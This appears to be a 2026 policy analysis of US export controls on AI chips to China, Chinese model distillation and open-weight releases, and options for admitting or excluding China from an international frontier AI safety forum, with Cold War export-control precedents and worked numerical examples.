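Chinese companies have bought large numbers of chips just below the US export-control threshold. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, with a combined list price above $35 billion. These sales are legal, but they reduce how much computing power the controls keep from China.

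The applications allow a rough estimate of r. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so Huawei's 2026 output equals about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell China in six months. If demand continued at that rate all year, the share would be about an eighth. Other Chinese firms also make AI chips, and applications may exceed what customers would have bought, so r could be higher. A range of 0.1 to 0.4 seems reasonable for chips of this class. For Nvidia's newest chips, r is close to zero because no Chinese company makes a chip that matches them.

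How long export controls deny China advanced computing power depends on American policy as well as on Huawei. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a Council on Foreign Relations estimate that three million Nvidia H200 chips would have given China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. A change in licensing could have shortened the denial by two or three years.

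### Rented computing

A Chinese company can rent time on American chips in a data centre in a third country. No chip crosses the Chinese border, so customs checks do not catch this, and neither r nor d covers it.

The Commerce Department filed a rule on remote access to GPUs on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The department's export-control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Under the main test, described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. "Significant" means the equivalent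 of about 750 H100s, counted across all linked sites. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule applies to chips already abroad, including when an owner changes how it uses them. European governments resisted American claims of this kind in the Siberian pipeline dispute. They may object less this time, because few countries outside China make competing chips, and data-centre owners need the next generation of chips from the same suppliers.

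The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion, with an exemption for American-owned buyers. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration one day before the department filed the rule. American officials evidently did not think a political commitment was enough to prevent diversion through a partner.

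### Did the controls slow China or speed up its industry?

Both sides of this argument can cite real figures. Those who think the controls backfired cite Nvidia's falling share of the Chinese AI-chip market. Analysts quoted by Tom's Hardware put that share at 66 per cent in 2024. By the first half of 2026 it had fallen to 34 per cent, with Huawei at 28 per cent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year. They argue that the United States removed the strongest competitor from Huawei's home market and gave Chinese companies a reason to buy local chips they would otherwise have avoided.

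The Chinese state has also organised to address the problem. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, one senior official, Ding, oversees both science policy and the group that directs money to "bottleneck technologies", and a national network launched in 2022 pools computing power much like an electricity grid.

Defenders of the controls answer that Chinese suppliers can gain market share at home without providing much computing power. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese suppliers hold more than half of China's AI chip market, but Nvidia still leads in training the most capable models. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

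The two sides are partly describing different controls. Limits on chip sales gave Huawei customers and revenue, but limits on chipmaking machines and memory restrict what it can build with that revenue. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, argues that Chinese factories could produce tens of millions of Huawei processors a year if they devoted all their advanced capacity to them. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that Huawei lacks the memory to go with them.

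The main disagreement is over how quickly Chinese memory will improve. *Escape Velocity*, by the analyst firm Futurum, puts China one product generation behind, while Epoch AI puts it two behind. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But by then Nvidia should get about nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times, so Huawei would still be far behind.

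It is also hard to say how much Chinese growth the controls caused. The Chinese government has been turning H200s away to build up its own suppliers, so it would probably have pushed companies towards Huawei even if the United States had kept selling. Being cut off in 2022 may have made that policy more urgent. China also might not have caught up in computing power without the controls, because American companies have much more to spend. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

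On present evidence, the controls have held back China's computing power but also helped its chip industry grow. The first effect is larger for now, and should remain so until at least 2030 if the limits on machines and memory hold. Huawei plans to get around SMIC's limits by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip built this way is not due until 2030.

### How far Chinese models trail

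China trails the United States by months in AI models and by years in chips. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led all open-weight models on an index compiled by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. It is still some months behind the best public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Bloomberg reports that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November, claiming that it rivals American models, but has not released the weights.

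Comparing released models understates the American lead. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, but nothing comparable has been reported about them.

China's models can be so close to the leading ones with so little computing power because training one good model only takes enough chips in one place for a few months, not a large share of the world's supply. Chinese firms can concentrate the chips they have, including smuggled ones, on a few large training runs. The shortage matters more for running experiments and serving many customers at once. Chip controls therefore do more to limit how widely China can use AI than to keep it from reaching a particular level of ability.

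### Open-weight release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and copies on private computers keep working whatever the developer or its government later decides. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer gives up the ability to watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model, which it would keep if it sold access only through its own servers.

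Under the American legal test for foreign availability, officials needed months to find out whether the Soviet bloc could get enough of a foreign machine. Anyone can download an open-weight model on the day of release, so officials would only have to judge its quality. Once a Chinese open-weight model can do something dangerous, forum members gain almost nothing by refusing to export a model with the same ability.

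Before that point, a group that withholds its models gains roughly as much time as those models are ahead of the best open-weight model. A few months may still be worth having, because software companies, for example, could use them to fix flaws that a new model could find. But if the rules slow the improvement of members' models, that lead shrinks.

American law has moved away from controlling model weights. A rule from January 2025 would have restricted exports of certain weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule on rented computing formally removed the entry for weights from the control list.

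### Distillation

Chinese developers can also train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation. Anyone with an account can collect these outputs. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

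Chinese officials had reportedly already defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the United States. It is standard, but that does not answer the complaint about breaking the terms of service. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one unnamed US official said the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

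Both accounts come from interested parties. The American official's version supports stricter rules on access, and people close to Chinese developers have reason to stress those developers' own skill. Two general points favour the second account. Training a leading model still takes a great deal of computing power and engineering, which distillation does not supply, and American companies can also study each other's outputs. But distillation is cheap and can pass on the results of expensive training in weeks.

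What a forum should do depends partly on how much of China's progress comes from distillation. If distillation explains most of it, capabilities are escaping through the members' own products, and American companies could lengthen the gap by detecting suspicious accounts and sharing what they find. If it explains little, these measures would inconvenience Chinese developers without slowing them much. Companies could test this by watching whether Chinese models fall further behind after access is tightened. They could run the same test when they decide not to release a model, since outsiders cannot distill a model kept for internal use.

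### Chinese models inside American companies

The older regimes focused on what left member countries. With open-weight models, members also import the outsider's product. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models, summarised in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Startups and large companies are adopting the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work. The chairs name Airbnb, DoorDash and the company that makes the coding tool Cursor.

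They call this a security risk and warn that removing Chinese models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. The government can enforce a ban on government use because it is the customer. Keeping the models out of private companies would be much harder because employees can download them for free.

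Leaving China out of an AI forum would make it harder both to enforce the forum's own rules and to restrict access to technology. If members agreed that developers must test a model for dangerous abilities before release, a company in a member country could still build its product on a Chinese model that no member had examined. The rule would then put the members' own developers at a disadvantage. American exporters made the same complaint under COCOM, when they lost sales to competitors subject to looser controls.

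### Moonshot's restraint

A developer outside the American-led forums may still limit what it releases. To reduce misuse, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on 23 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the change lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33 per cent.

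Moonshot gave up some ability that paying customers might have wanted, though no forum had required it to. It is also one of the six companies in the American advisory on distillation, so a firm that ignores one American demand may still share another American concern. Swedish companies similarly turned down communist orders in the 1950s without Sweden joining COCOM, though they were following government instructions.

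The effect was small, however. The new model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so someone with suitable data and computing power could probably train the missing skill back in. The step was also voluntary, so it binds nobody else, and Moonshot can drop it in its next release.

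## Membership options for a frontier AI forum

Governments that want common rules for frontier AI have four ways to deal with a leading AI country outside their group. They can deny it technology, ask it for matching pledges, meet it in a separate forum on a few shared risks, or admit it as a full member. Each option has a precedent in the older export-control regimes. But those regimes covered machine tools, missiles and nuclear fuel, and their record is a weaker guide to AI in several respects.

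### Limits of the comparison

An export-control regime tries to keep technology from outsiders. COCOM's members restricted milling machines because of what Soviet shipyards might do with them, not because the machines were dangerous at home. A forum on AI safety mainly tries to change how its members' own companies build, test and release models, since a model from any of them could lead to an accident or a terrorist attack. Sweden could supply goods that COCOM's members refused to sell, but the members did not fear that a Swedish factory would cause a catastrophe. An excluded AI developer could both supply technology that the forum's members withhold and cause a catastrophe with its own models.

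When a leading developer stays outside the forum, whether the members' restraint helps depends on the danger. A terrorist needs only one capable model, so a single permissive supplier can undo everyone else's caution. The risk of accidents, by contrast, adds up across developers, so if four of five equally careless developers become more careful, the overall risk falls even though the fifth has not changed. A safety forum can therefore do some good without a leading developer, where a denial regime would achieve almost nothing. It does less good if caution slows the members so much that the careless developer outside the forum takes the lead.

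Private firms build frontier models. They also made most of the goods COCOM restricted, but officials could try to stop those goods at the border. To limit how a company trains a model, officials need legal power over work inside the company and enough expertise to judge it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither the US nor the Chinese government has combined the two. The American centre that evaluates models cannot block a release, the security agencies have more authority but less experience of testing models, and China has no body clearly in charge of judging frontier risks. Either government might make a promise in good faith and fail to carry it out, as Norway did in the 1980s, when it had six licensing officials.

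*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that effective controls mostly focus on physical assets. Vermeer thinks a broad structure like the nuclear one could suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that officials can monitor. AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain might need something closer to the rules for genetic engineering. Large training runs are closer to the nuclear case, while published model weights are closer to genetic engineering.

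The comparison with nuclear exports holds up well for chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

The older regimes also had more time. Wassenaar's members can take three years to add a technology to their list, and the IAEA had existed for 13 years before it settled its standard inspection agreement. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a November 2026 passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a forum took three years to agree on a rule, every leading developer might long since have gained the ability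 the rule was meant to restrict.

### The four options

In the table, "rival" means a leading AI country outside the group. The rival is China for American-led groups and the United States for the World AI Cooperation Organization. The entries on legitimacy, compliance and leakage are judgements based on the older regimes.

| Option | Closest precedent | Legitimacy | Compliance | Leakage | Early signs of failure |
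|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the rival and deny it technology | COCOM and the Soviet Union | Low outside the group | Good while members agree about the threat | Low for the best chips, high for models | Allies stop matching controls; members' companies come to rely on the rival's models |
| Exclude it but seek matching pledges | Sweden in 1951; China's missile promises | Somewhat higher, because the rival accepts some rules | Depends on precise wording and on what the rival could lose | Lower for dangerous models if the rival keeps its word | The rival says its pledge does not cover a new model; a fresh promise follows each breach |
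| Share a narrow forum and keep technology in a closed group | The Soviet Union inside the Nuclear Suppliers Group while COCOM restricted it | High on the shared risks; the closed group still attracts complaints | Hard to check at first | Low for chips; some secrets may escape through joint work | Nobody staffs the incident channel; talks stop when chip controls tighten |
| Admit it fully | Russia in Wassenaar; China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group | Highest | Weak if the rival has a veto and there are no inspectors | Higher for technology; lower for dangerous models if all comply | The rival blocks new rules; other members move the real work elsewhere |

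### Excluding the rival and denying it technology

The best argument for denial is that it does not require trusting the rival. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power, which it considers the most important ingredient of frontier models, and that the countries in the lead can shape the rules for AI. On this view, the United States and its allies mainly need to avoid wasting that lead. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially from stricter controls.

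The main objection is that denial may weaken a rival's developers without making them more careful. Despite the chip controls, a Chinese company could release a dangerous model some months after the leaders. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, accuses Anthropic of holding its beliefs as dogma and ignoring evidence against them. The disagreement is partly about whether the lead in chips or the much smaller lead in models matters more. American companies are already adopting Chinese open-weight models, which is one of the early signs of failure.

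Belfield proposes an allied partnership in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would pool money, chips, energy and staff to train frontier models at secure sites. The partnership would follow the example of the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay part of the cost and gain access in return. Belfield rejects a joint project with China as "neither feasible nor desirable", because AI has far more military value than particle physics or fusion research and the risk of espionage is high.

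Belfield ranks the partnership above a purely private or purely national project on legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. It also ranks first for avoiding hostility, although a single US-led cluster containing much of the world's computing power might alarm China more than several competing companies do. The ranking compares only Western projects, so it doesn't show how the partnership would affect China's behaviour. Belfield's plan ends with agreements with adversaries, so their exclusion would not necessarily be permanent.

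### Excluding the rival but seeking pledges

A rival that will not join, or that members will not admit, can still pledge to restrain its own developers. The best argument for seeking such pledges is that they require little agreement on other issues. Swedish officials could tell their companies to follow COCOM's lists without abandoning neutrality, and Chinese officials might accept a testing rule more easily if they could present it as their own policy. But China kept its missile promises of the 1990s only where the text was precise, and it is harder to define a dangerous model than to set a limit on a missile's range.

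Belfield's other proposal would add a reward for meeting safety standards. An international AI agency would set and monitor the standards, and members of a Secure Chips Agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency found compliant. Belfield expects the agency to begin without China because of general hostility, Chinese anger over chip controls and Western fears of spying. The arrangement would therefore start by denying China those sales, but China could regain access by meeting the standards, so the proposal links the first two options.

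The first step would be a register of advanced chips, which might need reports from only six companies. Auditors would then randomly check that registered owners still had their chips. Later chips could help inspectors check their location. An inspector would send a chip a coded question and time the reply, which would take slightly longer if someone had moved the chip from Europe to China.

The plan looks harder now than it did in 2024. Smuggling has probably been large, not relatively small as Belfield thought. The Chinese government has also been turning away licensed H200s, so access to American chips may be a weaker reward than Belfield assumed, though the newest chips might still tempt it.

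Belfield also expects some countries to resent a system that lets only certain countries have advanced chips, as many resented the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The plan addresses this only in part, by letting any country qualify.

### An illustrative example: a six-month lead

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the members' companies develop a model that finds software flaws faster than anyone can repair them, and agree to withhold it for 18 months. One developer excluded from the forum trails them by six months and publishes its model's weights as soon as it catches up. Withholding the members' model then gives the world at most six months to prepare. For the other 12 months, the members lose sales without protecting anyone.

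Now suppose the excluded developer promises to hold its own model back for 12 months. If it keeps the promise, the full 18 months are available. If it keeps such promises half the time, then:

average time gained = 6 + (0.5 × 12) = 12 months

In any single case, the world gets either six months or 18, not the average. If software companies need nine months to repair the flaws, they never finish in time without the pledge, but do in half of all cases with it. If they need five months, the pledge makes no difference, and if they need two years, even perfect compliance would not give them enough time.

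The more developers the forum excludes, the less valuable its pledges are, because a release by any one of those developers is enough to undercut them. The table assumes that each excluded developer trails by six months and decides independently whether to release.

| Excluded developers | How often each keeps its pledge | Chance that all keep it | Average time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Never | 0% | 6 months |
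| One | Half the time | 50% | 12 months |
| Two | Half the time | 25% | 9 months |
| Three | Half the time | 12.5% | 7.5 months |
| Any number | Always | 100% | 18 months |

With three unreliable developers, the members gain only six weeks more than with no pledges. A single national law binding all three would avoid compounding their unreliability, so the members have a strong reason to seek a pledge from the rival's government as well as its companies.

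The example also assumes that the gap stays at six months. Withholding a model might lengthen the gap by preventing distillation, but theft of the model's weights would shorten it. *America First*, a newsletter essay, considers it very plausible that a slower pace in the United States would also slow open models elsewhere. It adds that companies could release models more slowly while advancing quickly in private, so members might keep a larger lead than the public could see. This would help against misuse but not against accidents inside the companies.

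The members' own pause may also delay dangerous AI abilities by less than its length. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that this would delay dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days because other research continues, though he thinks the forecast somewhat underestimates the effect.

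Lifland disagrees with Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) mainly about how much time the world needs to make AI safe. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks safety will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If Amodei is right, a group without China might gain enough time, but if Lifland is right, only an agreement that includes China could.

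### Sharing a narrow forum

Under the third option, the rival helps manage a few dangers that both sides fear, while a separate group controls advanced technology. COCOM played that separate role while the Soviet Union belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States and China are now moving towards the same arrangement, with American chip controls kept outside their AI dialogue. Amodei's proposals also fit this option, since he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

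The best argument for including both the United States and China is that their governments want to avoid some of the same disasters. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control of AI systems. It suggests common rules for models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations, testing before release, and a report within about 72 hours of a serious incident.

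There is less agreement than the article's title suggests, since GCSP concedes that loss of control is the most disputed of the four dangers. A limit based on training computation might also miss a smaller model that learned its abilities by distillation. But a short list of dangers is easier to negotiate than general rules for AI, and it gives the rival fewer issues to block.

Not every kind of cooperation is equally safe. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four ways in which joint safety research could backfire. It might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give the rival a chance to sabotage shared systems. They then compare four areas of work:

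- **Verification** means checking a claim that a developer has already made, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. This seldom makes AI more capable, although inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security.
- **Protocols** are agreed procedures, for example for reporting incidents. Governments can write them from knowledge both sides already have.
- **Shared infrastructure**, such as computers and software tools, is riskier because a partner could use it for other purposes or hide flaws in it.
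- **Joint evaluations** can reveal secrets, especially when they test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

They judge verification and protocols easier to share than the other two. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear explosion. Both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

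Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a government could plant a weakness in a jointly developed verification tool and then fake compliance. They suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. This would work better for software than for inspecting a military data centre.

Asia Society thinks misuse of AI for biological and nuclear weapons may be the easiest early subject for the two governments, since neither wants other countries or groups to acquire such abilities. This seems to conflict with the warning about weapons tests. The governments could avoid the conflict by agreeing on what developers must test for and what developers must do if a model fails, while each government keeps its test questions secret.

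The American plan for the dialogue partly matches this advice. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to set up the incident channel and exchange best practices for testing models before release. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged them in September to go further and discuss how to slow AI development, though it did not expect a treaty.

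China could reasonably object that the United States wants its help managing a technology while trying to stop it from obtaining that technology. Each new chip control puts the safety talks at risk. In *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), a report by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, analysts list new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the recent improvement in US-China relations. American and Soviet officials kept discussing nuclear exports after the invasion of Afghanistan, but by then they had followed a common policy for more than a decade.

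A narrow forum can also become a place where officials talk and nothing changes. The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not survive the change of American administration. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the dialogue being staffed by general diplomats and White House officials, without the agencies that understood the models. The incident channel may also lapse. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements as of 17 November did not identify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. A more serious sign of failure would be one government learning of the other's incident from news reports rather than through the channel.

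### Admitting the rival fully

The best argument for full admission is that a forum including every leading developer's government could set the same rules for all of them. Companies in careful countries would then no longer lose business to less careful ones. Belfield accepts that a common forum could reduce this undercutting but doubts that China will be in it. Under full admission, the members would also decide together who may buy the best chips. The United States is unlikely to accept that while it treats China as the main country to deny them to.

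The strongest objection to admitting a rival is that it can join, vote and cheat. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) studies five international security agreements for lessons about AI, and the worst case comes from the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union was a member but secretly ran a weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people. The convention had no inspectors, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when two of the programme's scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

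Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement will need strong verification, such as on-site and short-notice inspections. They describe a treaty between the United States and China, modelled on the START nuclear arms treaties, and a broader agreement that gives the leading AI countries extra voting power, but they do not choose between them. The treaty is closer to a narrow forum with binding rules, and the broader agreement resembles full admission.

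A forum could admit a rival as a full member without giving it a veto. According to Wasil and colleagues, the chemical weapons inspectorate's executive council usually decides by a two-thirds majority, and a state must accept an inspection that another member demands unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology and fills the rest by election. An AI agency could similarly guarantee seats to the United States and China without letting either block a decision alone.

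Even strong rules depend on continued consent. Russia halted American inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the warhead limits, but they could no longer properly check each other's compliance. After inspectors found that Syria had used chemical weapons, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights, but Russia protected Syria from punishment by the UN Security Council.

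*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that critics of proposals for an "IAEA for AI" raise the same enforcement problem, and that several researchers prefer to combine features of different institutions. A forum could, for example, borrow the IAEA's inspections and leave scientific assessment to a separate panel.

Members of an agreement often get something in return for the restrictions they accept, such as the IAEA's help with civilian nuclear power. This is harder to arrange for AI, because the most attractive thing members could share is access to powerful models or chips, which the agreement would be meant to control. Sharing tools for particular uses, such as repairing software, would be safer but might not be enough to attract China.

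Full admission has little support in Washington. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China gives up little by taking this position as long as the United States refuses, so Xi's call is weak evidence that China would accept inspectors.

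To find out whether China would accept a slowdown, Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development to show that it is serious, then try to negotiate an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race whatever the terms, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead, and try to slow China down. The plan first seeks the kind of binding agreement that full admission would require, and falls back on denial if China refuses. Its weakest point is the opening pause, because American companies would give up part of their lead before China had promised anything.
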